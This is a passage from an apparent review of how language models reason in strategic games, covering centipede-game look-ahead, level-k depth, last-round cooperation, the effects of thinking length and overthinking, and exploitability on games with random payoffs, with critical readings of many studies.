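At move 6, player 2 gets $12.80 by stopping and $6.40 by passing, so she stops. Player 1 can foresee this at move 5. Passing would leave him with $3.20 instead of $6.40, so he stops too. For the same reason, the player whose turn it is stops at move 4 ($3.20 against $1.60), move 3 ($1.60 against $0.80), move 2 ($0.80 against $0.40) and move 1 ($0.40 against $0.20). Player 1 therefore stops immediately, and the two players get a total of 50 cents instead of the $32 they could have had.

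A player's induction horizon is the number of moves from the end over which the player gets this reasoning right. A player with a horizon of two knows what to do at moves 5 and 6, but can't see the end from earlier moves and will probably pass there because the payoffs keep growing. If two players with this horizon both pass until move 5, Player 1 stops there and they end up with $6.40 and $1.60. Each extra move of look-ahead by both players ends the game one move sooner and halves the total.

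### How look-ahead differs from level-k depth

Unlike backward induction, which starts from the end of the game, level-k reasoning starts from a belief about the opponent. Suppose that a level-0 player always passes. (The choices from level 1 upwards are the same if a level-0 player tosses a coin at each move.) At level 1, player 1 never stops and player 2 stops at move 6. At level 2, player 1 expects player 2 to stop at move 6, so he stops at move 5. At level 3, player 2 expects that and stops at move 4. The stopping point moves one move earlier with each level, so player 1 stops at move 1 only when he reaches level 6.

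If player 1 stops at move 5, he may be looking only two moves ahead, or he may have studied the whole game and concluded that his opponent will wait until move 6. One way to tell is to inform him that player 2 reasons perfectly. If he passed earlier only because he expected a shallow opponent, he should now stop at move 1. But if he can't work back more than two moves, he won't know what a perfect reasoner would do at move 2, so the information won't help him.

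Schipper and Zhou (2024) point out in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* that players can also learn about each other during a sequential game. In their version of the level-k model, players assume that the opponent has the highest level below their own that fits the moves so far. In the centipede game above, a level-7 player 2 first expects a level-6 opponent, who would stop at move 1. If player 1 passes, player 2 lowers her estimate to level 5, and after a second pass, to level 3. A player 2 who relies on backward induction doesn't adjust her expectations this way. At move 4 she still expects player 1 to stop at move 5, although he has already passed twice.

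### Why a player who sees the end might pass

Passing is often sensible even for someone who has solved the game. At move 1, player 1 can stop and take $0.40. If he passes, he gets $0.20 if player 2 stops and at least $1.60 if she passes. Passing therefore has the higher expected payoff if he thinks the chance that she will pass is above one in seven. The payoffs double with each move, so this threshold is the same at each of the first five moves.

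At move 6, player 2's doubts about player 1 no longer matter. If she passes, she gives up $6.40 and player 1 gets $22.40 more, so the only plausible reasons for passing are generosity or a mistake. A generous player may also pass earlier in the game, where an observer could easily conclude that she isn't looking far ahead.

Experiments with people suggest that doubt about an opponent's sophistication matters a good deal. In *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, Levin and Zhang (2022) propose a model where each player thinks the opponent is naive with probability λ and otherwise as sophisticated as the player. They fitted it to a centipede experiment with chess players and students. The best-fitting λ was largest when only students played, smallest when only chess players did, and in between when the two groups met. Changing λ was enough for the model to fit most of the results well, though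 chess players may simply look further ahead than students.

People usually pass several times in this game, so a language model that passes early may be acting on what it has read about how people play it.

### Language models in the centipede game

Backward induction requires finding a best response at every move, and the models of early 2024 often failed to find even one. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions about economic decisions, graded by difficulty. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo did best, but it too fell to the level of guessing at the grade where best-response questions begin.

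Current models can usually find a best response, so it is now reasonable to ask how many moves ahead they look. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) had eight models play a six-move centipede game with their reasoning modes off. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 at each move, and a player who stops takes three-quarters of it. If nobody stops, each player gets nothing in one version and half the pot in the other. Backward induction leads to stopping at move 1 in both versions. The researchers had each model act as the player to move at each of the six points and recorded the probability it gave to stopping.

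On most moves, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B stopped almost every time, as backward induction recommends. However, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B scored below 23% on a comprehension test about the rules, while most of the models scored above 97%. A model that doesn't understand the rules of a game probably can't work back through six moves of it. The published prompts always label stopping as option X, so a model that tends to answer X would produce the same results.

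The larger models' choices are more informative, but they don't reveal a horizon either. GPT-5.4 was certain to stop only from move 3 onwards. A horizon of four would explain this, but so could the payoffs, because the pot grows by a smaller proportion as play goes on, which makes passing harder to justify. The table, calculated from the study's payoffs, shows how likely the opponent must be to pass for passing to have the higher expected payoff.

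| Move | Payoff from stopping | Payoff if the opponent stops next | Payoff if the opponent passes and the player then stops | Chance of a pass needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 90 | 14% |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 120 | 33% |
| 3 | 90 | 40 | 150 | 45% |
| 4 | 120 | 50 | 180 | 54% |

At moves 5 and 6, stopping pays more whatever the other player does. A player who has solved the whole game and thinks the opponent passes 40% of the time will therefore pass at moves 1 and 2 and stop from move 3 onwards. GPT-5.4 may look only four moves ahead, or it may have solved the whole game and reasonably expect its opponent to pass some of the time.

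GPT-5.1, released less than six months earlier, always passed in the version that ends with an even split, even at move 6, where it only had to compare two payoffs. That looks like a preference for the fair outcome. In the version that ends with nothing for either player, GPT-5.1 became much more likely to stop in the second half of the game. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B became less likely to stop at move 4 in both versions. A limited horizon can't explain this drop, because a player who has worked out what to do at one move should also know what to do at later moves.

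Comparing games of different lengths would measure a horizon more directly. Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* used centipede games of six and ten moves, but combined them with three other games into one score for strategic depth. Scores were higher with thinking in all three pairs compared: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 against V3. The increase may partly reflect longer look-ahead, but it may also come from better guesses in the guessing game. The study's 11–20 game also has the wrong equilibrium, as an earlier section explained.

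### The last round of a repeated game

Repeated games also test whether a player looks ahead. In Teo's public goods game, a player who puts in nothing instead of all 20 tokens gains 12 tokens that round. If the other players respond by putting in nothing from then on, the player earns 12 fewer tokens in every later round than under full cooperation. So cooperating can be worthwhile if enough rounds are likely to follow. When the players know which round is the last, they no longer have this reason to cooperate in it. A player who reasons backwards sees that nobody will cooperate in the last round whatever happens in the one before, so there is no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and so on back to the first.

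Teo tested the Qwen 2.5 models on a game of exactly ten rounds and on one in which each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. The 32B instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the end was uncertain, depending on the temperature. The smaller models, and the versions of every size without instruction tuning, contributed no differently in the two games.

The 32B model's response is in the right direction, and the model could not have reached it just by counting the rounds to come. The uncertain game lasts only five rounds on average, so counting would have given it more reason to cooperate in the ten-round game. The model must either have worked back from the end or have known the textbook lesson that cooperation is easier to sustain when a game has no fixed end.

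Teo then told the model that it was in the final round. Backward induction starts with that round and prescribes contributing nothing in it, but the model contributed its usual amount at every temperature except one, and Teo treats the exception as noise. Over the ten rounds, the models' contributions rose at every model size, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, whereas people's contributions fell by 0.91.

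These results favour Teo's explanation that the model was recalling a general lesson, but they aren't conclusive. Instruction tuning raised the models' first contributions, so the 32B model may have a tendency to cooperate that persists even when it detects that the game is ending. The published prompt for the last-round test is also confusing, because it describes a ten-round game but shows the results of only two rounds before announcing the final one.

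Teo cites Affonso's study as showing that leading models stop cooperating in the last round, but the study's results are more mixed. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in ten-round games, mostly versions of the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 32.1% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
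| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 50.0% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 65.5% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 62.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 64.4% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 62.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |

The two Gemini models and GPT-4.1 almost completely stopped cooperating in round 10, the last round, while three of the four Claude models kept cooperating more than half the time. This split doesn't follow capability, because Claude Opus 4.6 is much more capable than GPT-4.1, an older standard model. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected, so it may have treated the last round like any other. Affonso suggests that these Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction to such decisions.

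Even the Gemini models' behaviour is weak evidence of backward induction. Defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma takes only one step of reasoning. Backward induction properly begins with the next step, realising that defection in round 10 removes the reason to cooperate in round 9. A player who took that step would stop cooperating before the last round, and one with a longer horizon would stop even earlier. None of the three models that stopped cooperating in round 10 cooperated much less in round 9 than in round 8, which suggests that their horizon is one round.

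But stopping earlier would often have been a mistake. Affonso tested the leading models only against programs with fixed strategies. One was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In the study's basic prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays 5. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat:

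- cooperating throughout earns 30 points;
- defecting only in round 10 earns 32;
- defecting in rounds 9 and 10 earns 30;
- defecting in every round, as backward induction recommends, earns 14.

A model that has correctly identified its opponent as a tit-for-tat player should therefore do what Gemini 3 Pro did. The same can be true if the opponent only might be one. Levin and Zhang describe 1982 work by Kreps and colleagues showing that even a tiny probability of facing such a player can be enough to keep cooperation from unravelling. A model that cooperates until the final round could therefore be looking ahead one round or ten. To find out which, an experimenter would have to convince the model that its opponent also reasons backwards and expects the model to do the same.

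### Accuracy by move in board games

Board games such as chess avoid these problems because one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players gain nothing by cooperating. A player who searches the game correctly gets the best result that can be guaranteed against any opponent. If a position has a known best move, any other move is an error, whatever the player believes about the opponent. Some of these games are still poor tests of look-ahead because a player can follow a simple rule instead of searching. For example, if two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile and whoever takes the last stone wins, a player only needs to leave a multiple of four stones after each turn.

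*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (October 2026) reports how often three small models trained with reinforcement learning chose a best move, broken down by model and move number.

| Model | Moves 5–6 | Move 7 onwards | Two or fewer legal moves | Five or more legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 73.3% | 88.4% | 89.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 37.3% | 57.8% | 62.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.7% | 17.0% | 14.7% | 32.3% |

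Both Qwen models were more accurate late in the game, which is consistent with their being able to look only a few moves ahead. But late positions also tend to have fewer legal moves, so random guesses are more often right. With two legal moves, a guess is right at least half the time, and the 0.5B model did only moderately better than that. According to the study, the difference between positions with few and many legal moves is largely due to chance. Chance probably also explains much of the difference between late and middle positions. The Llama model did worse late in the game, which suggests that it had not learned to recognise even positions where the game was about to end.

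The larger Qwen model was 36 percentage points more accurate than the smaller one at moves 5–6 and 31 points more accurate from move 7 onwards. If the benefit of size came mainly from looking further ahead, these two gaps would probably differ more. However, results from two very small models are weak evidence about models hundreds of times their size.

Researchers have also examined what models write before they move. *Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan Game?* (2025) counted the steps that Llama models wrote per move in a traditional Vietnamese board game. The 70B model sometimes wrote more than 250 steps, the 8B model reached around 150, and the 3B model mostly stayed below 100. The study presents this as evidence that larger models plan further ahead. However, it did not check whether the steps were correct, and a model can write many steps without looking more than one move ahead.

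*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) tested whether the look-ahead that models write down affects the moves they choose. The researchers extracted the tree of possible moves and replies from each model's reasoning, then tried to predict the model's move in two ways. One method used the full tree and assumed that each side would choose its best option at every point. The other used only the positions immediately after each possible first move.

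These methods can give different answers. Suppose one move leads to a position that looks worth +3 to the player, but the opponent has a reply that lowers it to −5. Another move leads to a position worth +1, and the opponent's best reply lowers it to 0. A player who uses the full tree chooses the second move, while a player who ignores the replies chooses the first. The study concludes that language models do not act on their deeper search. Their reasoning may include the damaging reply, but their choices look more like those of a player who has not considered it.

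If this holds generally, the length of a model's written search is a poor measure of how far ahead it looks, and training a model to write more will not necessarily make it look further. The strongest current models' lead in Shadarevian and colleagues' card games is still the best sign that they look further ahead, but it doesn't show how many moves ahead they can look.

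## What more thinking tokens do to the answer

There is a good theoretical reason to expect models to choose better when they write more, even if they often ignore the deeper parts of the search they write out. In experiments, the first few hundred or few thousand tokens usually help, but later ones often add nothing and sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and science questions, and only a little from games.

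### Why written steps should help

A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one below. This limits how many calculations the model can do one after another before it produces the next token. But when it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of its input, and the next pass can use it.

In iterated best response, each step depends on the result of the one before. In the Ring 11–20 game, a level-4 player can't choose 18 without knowing that level-3 players choose 11, which depends on level-2 players choosing 14. A model can work out one best response at a time if it writes these numbers down, but if it has to answer immediately, it must compute the whole chain within its layers.

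Theorists have proved general versions of this argument for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Two of the main papers are *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* by Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024). Roughly, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems that break up into many small calculations done side by side. If it can write enough steps first, it can solve any problem an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size). These proofs show what a transformer could compute with the right weights, but training may not find those weights.

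The argument is weaker for small games, where a network can compute a chain of best responses without working through each step in turn. Suppose it works out the best reply to every number a player can choose in the Ring game. Combining this table with itself gives the choice two steps on, and repeating this gives four steps and then eight, so a chain of eight best responses needs only three rounds of combining. In simpler games, a model can also follow a pattern, such as subtracting two at each step in the modified 11–20 game. Writing out the steps should matter most for long chains and for games with many options.

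### Allowing, forcing and comparing lengths

Researchers have studied the effect of thinking length in three ways, which measure different things. They have raised a model's token limit, made it use a set number of tokens, and compared traces whose length was left to the model.

Raising the limit on thinking tokens may change nothing, because a model doesn't have to use all the tokens it is allowed. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave four reasoning models decision problems designed to reveal biases and recorded how many thinking tokens they used.

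| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Raising the thinking-token limit eightfold made almost no difference to how much GPT-5.1 thought, because the service relaying the requests converted each limit into a general effort level. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. A study that reported only the limits could conclude that thinking has no effect when the amount of thinking had barely changed. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens used, and found no reliable fall in bias as thinking increased.

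Experimenters can control how long a model reasons, usually by cutting it off if it goes on too long and preventing it from stopping if it would finish too early. But training may not have prepared the model to continue past the point where it would have answered.

Comparing traces whose length the model chose avoids this problem but introduces another, because models tend to write more on harder tasks. The numbers in this table are invented to show what can happen.

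| | Short traces | Correct | Long traces | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Hard problems | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All problems | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 | 59 (59%) |

Longer thinking goes with better answers on both the easy and the hard problems, but when the two are pooled, long traces look 21 percentage points worse because more of them come from hard problems. Comparing several traces for the same problem removes this distortion, but a model that makes a mistake may still write more while trying to recover.

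### Choosing a bid with a fixed number of tokens

Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, forced exact thinking lengths on six small reasoning models in an auction where the winner pays their own bid. The prompt gave the value of the item to the model and a menu of five or seven bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. The best bid is the one with the highest value of

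(value − bid) × chance of winning

If the item is worth $100, for example, a bid of $60 with a 50% chance of winning earns $20 on average, while a bid of $80 with an 80% chance earns $16.

The researchers estimated the chances from eBay closing prices and scored the bids on held-out auctions. The table shows the average profit as a share of the best available profit. Bidding at random scores 0.711, and a calculator that applies the formula scores 0.981. In the last column, the models could stop at any point up to a limit of 4,096 tokens.

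| Model | 0 tokens | 256 | 512 | 768 | Free to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.775 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.829 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.867 | 0.916 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.763 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.907 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.833 | 0.916 | 0.980 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 0.740 | 0.749 | 0.875 | 0.897 | not run |

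The first 256 thinking tokens add very little, and most of the gain comes later, when the models finish evaluating all the options. Half of the traces had covered every option by 440–656 tokens with five options, and by 544–840 with seven. In one trace, Qwen3-4B had calculated that option A was the best so far when the experimenters cut it off partway through evaluating option E. It answered C, the highest bid. When allowed to continue, it finished E and chose A.

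This is good evidence that tokens help a model complete a best response. It doesn't show whether they help a model repeat that step, because the prompt supplies the chances of winning and the model never has to work out what other bidders expect. If each step in a longer chain of best responses needed a full comparison like this, five steps would take several thousand tokens, though a model that found a pattern would need far fewer.

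The three Qwen models also show how size and thinking time can substitute for each other. When free to stop thinking on their own, they did equally well, but the 4B model used a median of 1,390 tokens, the 8B model 1,226 and the 14B model 980. The 14B model still used about two and a half times as much computation as the 4B model, because a larger model does more computation per token.

Models sometimes completed the calculation and then chose a bid other than the one that was best by their own figures. These choices accounted for 61% of Granite's shortfall against the calculator at 768 tokens. When the DeepSeek and Qwen models chose wrongly, they tended towards the highest bid on the menu, which is the most likely to win but leaves the least profit. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* found a similar gap between what models write and what they do.

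Forcing the length of a model's thinking can also distort its score in ways that have little to do with reasoning. When the experimenters asked Phi for its answer at 768 tokens without first inserting the marker that closes its thinking, it recovered only 42% of the gap between its score without thinking and the calculator's score. With the marker, it recovered 84%. When they asked Qwen3-8B to end by listing the profit from every option, its recovery at 768 tokens fell from 66% to 44%, mostly because the longer lists no longer fitted.

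### Judging new games at low and high effort

Commercial models often let users choose a level of effort but not an exact number of thinking tokens. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the outcome of 121 variants of noughts and crosses, most of them new. In an exploratory test, they ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high effort. The level hardly affected how closely the predictions matched people's, but it did affect how closely they matched the result of optimal play.

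Two of the games where GPT-5's predictions changed most illustrate the effect of extra reasoning effort. A player wins by getting three in a row, but the first player's row must be diagonal. A prediction of 1 means the first player is certain to win, and −1 means they are certain to lose.

| Board | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | −0.63 | −0.21 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
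| 10 × 10 | −0.74 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The right answer is 1 in both games. On the smaller board, the first player takes the centre, which lies on two long diagonals, and the second player can block only one. The first player then takes a square next to the centre on the other diagonal and threatens to complete a row at either end. The second player can stop only one of these threats and doesn't yet have enough pieces to win. The same plan works near the middle of the larger board.

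This plan is only five moves long, but a player who doesn't look for it could easily assume that the handicap favours the second player. GPT-5 seems to have made that mistake at low effort. These examples show that more effort can correct a failure to look ahead, but not how often it does, since Collins and colleagues listed these games because the predictions differed so much.

Across all the games, the number of tokens models chose to use was not strongly related to how close they came to optimal play. One reason may be that much of the text isn't look-ahead. When the researchers classified the reasoning of three models, they found simulated play in 15% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, 35% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 44% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. More than three-quarters of each model's traces contained comparisons with familiar games. The models that simulated play more often also made better predictions,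 although they differ in many other ways.

### Length and style in small matrix games

Jia and colleagues claim that longer reasoning doesn't consistently improve strategic choices. They base this on the average number of tokens that three models wrote in three games.

| Game | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 7,747 | 8,938 | 10,980 |
| Cooperation | 3,198 | 5,967 | 1,765 |
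| Prisoner's dilemma | 3,473 | 5,944 | 2,318 |

Jia and colleagues point out that o1 had the highest estimated depth in the competitive game and R1 the joint highest in the cooperation game, and that each wrote the least in the game where it led. But o3-mini had the highest estimate in the prisoner's dilemma and wrote the most. It also tied with R1 in the cooperation game while writing more than three times as much. With only nine averages from three models, we can't separate the effect of length from other differences between the models, and the depth estimates also have problems. Comparing traces of different lengths from the same model would be more useful. In the competitive game, for instance, o1's traces ranged from 3,994 to 14,858 tokens over 30 trials.

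The analysis of what the models wrote is more convincing. Researchers classified the traces without knowing which model had produced them. They found that o1 nearly always looked for the option with the least bad worst case, and sometimes assumed that the opponent wanted to hurt it. By contrast, o3-mini usually predicted the opponent's move and responded to it. R1 began by asking what the opponent would want for itself, which worked well when the players' interests were aligned and badly when they were opposed. (Some of these traces were summaries, so they may leave out part of the reasoning.)

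A model that chooses the wrong method can apply it at length without getting closer to a good choice. When Jia and colleagues asked two standard models to think step by step, GPT-4o wrongly assumed that its opponent was trying to minimise its payoff, and it built the rest of its reasoning on that assumption without questioning it. Claude 3 Opus misread some of the payoffs, but the extra steps gave it a chance to notice and correct the mistake.

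The content of a model's reasoning may therefore matter more than its length. In Kraishan's study, telling models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering made an irrelevant number less likely to influence their estimates. This happened on all five problems of that kind, but five are too few to be confident about the effect.

### Wasteful and harmful overthinking

A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning past the point where it helps. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (*Thinking Past the Answer*, 2026) distinguish cases where the model reaches the right answer and keeps it, which only wastes tokens, from cases where it reaches the right answer and then switches to a wrong one. To tell them apart, they cut each reasoning trace at every line break and had the model answer from what it had written so far.

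Most of the questions were about images. If the models had stopped when they first reached the right answer, their scores would have been nearly 10 percentage points higher on average. They reached a correct answer and then lost it on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of questions without listed options. Methods for shortening the reasoning traces cut waste by up to half but did not prevent these losses.

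The 10-point figure probably overstates the harm, because stopping at the first correct answer requires an answer key and gives credit for lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among four options at ten points in its trace would pick the right one at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should have produced more lost answers on multiple-choice questions than on the others, but they found fewer. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain all the lost answers, though the two sets of questions may also differ in other ways.

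Forcing models to keep thinking has a much larger effect. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested three small reasoning models on mathematics problems. Whenever a model tried to finish thinking, they replaced the end marker with the word "Wait". In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Accuracy also rose and then fell in their other tests of this kind.

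Their explanation is that continued thinking makes a model's answers more varied. In a simplified version, answers lie along a line, and the model's answers spread around an average that is a distance d from the target. The expected reward is proportional to

e^(−d² / 2S) / √S

where S is the variance of the model's answers plus a fixed amount for how close an answer has to be to earn a reward. This is largest when S = d². A model that is usually wrong can therefore gain from more varied answers, because some of them will land near the target. A model that is already centred on the target can only lose. The researchers did find that answers became more varied as they added more "Waits". However, answers to mathematics problems don't really lie along a line, and a model that becomes confused for any reason will give more varied answers.

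Ghosal and colleagues suggest dividing the same number of tokens among several independent reasoning traces and taking the most common answer, which raised accuracy by up to about 20%. This could backfire in games where a player needs to be unpredictable. In the 11–20 game, for example, a model that always submitted its most common request would be easy to undercut.

Larger models on harder problems seem to tolerate forced thinking better. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced the 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 to think for between 500 and 16,000 tokens on competition mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On a second set of problems, the best length was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

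Zhou and colleagues also report that from about 7,000 tokens onwards, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This conflicts with their accuracy figures. From 8,000 tokens onwards, they list 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy, but it rose from 53.8% to 54.9%. They add that accuracy declined with length in traces that the model lengthened on its own, but the longer traces may have dealt with harder problems.

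Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, avoid both forced continuation and differences in difficulty. They let six reasoning models think freely, cut each trace at many points, and sampled 16 answers at each point. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy had peaked, and final accuracy was 9.03 percentage points below the highest measured level. The share of tokens after the peak did not predict how far accuracy fell. On a set of standard mathematics problems, 78.8% of tokens came after the peak and accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while on difficult science questions 61.4% came after the peak and accuracy fell by 17.0 points.

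The 9-point drop is also partly an artefact of picking the highest of many noisy measurements. An average trace in this study would give about 16 answers at each of 33 points. If a model's chance of answering correctly stayed at exactly 50% throughout such a trace, the best point would still show about 75% by luck, and the method would record a 25-point drop although the model's chance had not changed. This distortion disappears when a model always gives the same answer, which may be why the measured harm is so small for the standard mathematics problems.

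Three of the six models are versions of DeepSeek-R1 in different sizes. The measured drop was 13.4 points at 7B, 9.5 at 14B and 8.9 at 32B, while the share of tokens after the peak stayed between 65% and 69%. Larger models may be better at keeping a correct answer but no better at stopping soon after the peak. The smaller models may also just have been less certain, which would have inflated their drop.

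### A game may have no natural stopping point

A model can overthink a game without making a mistake, because each further step of reasoning is a correct best response to opponents who reason one step less. In mathematics, a model that replaces a correct answer with a wrong one has made a mistake somewhere, and it can often check its answer by putting it back into the problem. When players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, a model can check the arithmetic behind a guess of 14.8, but whether 22.2 would have been better depends on the other players.

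In some games, such as the guessing game, the reasoning eventually settles and the numbers stop changing noticeably. In others, the best replies cycle. Jia and colleagues give an example of a competitive game in which one player chooses among three rows and the other among three columns, both numbered from 0. The table follows the best replies, starting from row 0.

| If the other player chooses | The best reply is | It earns | The alternatives earn |
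|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | Column 2 | 8 | 5 or −10 |
| Column 2 | Row 1 | 8 | −5 |
| Row 1 | Column 0 | 10 | 0 or −5 |
| Column 0 | Row 0 | 10 | 0 or −10 |

A model that keeps following this chain will return to where it started, unless it works out that it needs to mix its choices. But in the cooperation game, the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate, so the reasoning ends there.

The token counts fit this explanation. In the competitive game, o3-mini wrote 1.5 times as many tokens as in the cooperation game, o1 2.4 times as many and R1 6.2 times as many. Jia and colleagues describe R1 as repeatedly doubting itself in the competitive game and looping without improving its answer. However, the competitive game has nine cells and the cooperation game only four, so the models had more to work out anyway.

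Other evidence also suggests that endless regress is not a common problem. The best replies in the 11–20 game also form a cycle, but the reasoning models that Kader and Lee tested mostly stopped after one step or none. Zhang and Sarkar's models seemed to iterate further than a non-strategic opponent warranted, but this was largely a result of how they were scored.

A direct test would give the same model two games of equal size, one where successive best replies converge and one where they cycle, and count how often the model returns to an option it has already rejected. The experimenter could then tell the model how many steps its opponent reasons. If the reasoning traces are long because the model has no stopping point, this information should shorten them, and shorten them most in the game where best replies cycle.

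## Computing a solution or recalling one

A model that defects in a one-off prisoner's dilemma may have compared the payoffs, or it may have recalled the textbook answer. To tell the difference, researchers test models on games whose solutions are unlikely to appear in the training data. They either generate the payoffs at random or take a famous game and change its payoffs or the names of its actions.

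A model can remember a specific answer, such as "play rock, paper and scissors equally often", or a general method, such as ruling out actions that are never worth choosing. Only the method helps in an unfamiliar game, and a model that applies it to new payoffs is computing the solution in any useful sense.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Many games with random payoffs have equilibria in which players mix their actions, so researchers need a score that can judge probabilities. Exploitability is the usual choice. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, let A be the table of the row player's payoffs. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose their actions. Then

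exploitability = max_i (Aq)_i − min_j (pᵀA)_j

The first term is the most the row player could earn on average against q. The second is the least the row player could earn on average when using p. At an equilibrium neither player can do better by switching, so the two terms are equal and exploitability is zero.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which paper beats rock for 3 points instead of 1. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

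| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Paper | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose both players follow the usual advice and choose each action a third of the time. If only the row player switched to paper, they would earn an average of (3 + 0 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67 a round. If only the column player switched to paper, the row player would average −0.67. Exploitability is therefore 0.67 − (−0.67) ≈ 1.33.

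At the equilibrium, both players choose rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. Every action then earns 0 on average, and exploitability is 0. A win with paper is worth more than in the ordinary game, yet players use paper less often because each guards against it with scissors.

Nie and colleagues divide exploitability by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs to get a score between 0 and 1, and they count a score below 0.10 as a success. In the game above, equal mixing scores 1.33/12 ≈ 0.11 and just fails. If paper beat rock for 2 points, equal mixing would score 0.08 and pass, even though the equilibrium strategy would then be to play scissors half the time. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) gave that 2-point version to a model, which replied much as it did to the ordinary game. A model that ignores a small change in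 payoffs can therefore still count as successful.

### Games with random payoffs

Nie and colleagues tested the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on tables of random whole numbers from −9 to 9. The tables had no names or stories, and the model had to give a set of probabilities for each player. They then trained copies of the model on new 2×2 and 3×3 games with their solutions, and tested the copies on games up to 7×7. In the results table, "best of four" means a game counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The maximin rule picks the single action whose worst outcome is least bad.

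| Size | Untrained, best of four | Maximin rule | Trained, best of four | Trained, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 34% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| 3×3 | 18% | 74% | 97% | 84% |
| 4×4 | 20% | 38% | 78% | 49% |
| 5×5 | 2% | 28% | 61% | 33% |
| 6×6 | 2% | 28% | 50% | 23% |
| 7×7 | 0% | 10% | 32% | 12% |

The untrained model did badly even on the smallest games. In about two-thirds of random 2×2 zero-sum games, neither player needs to randomize, and the maximin rule finds the equilibrium without calculating probabilities. The model solved only half as many games as this rule. Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut its success rate from 34% to 10%.

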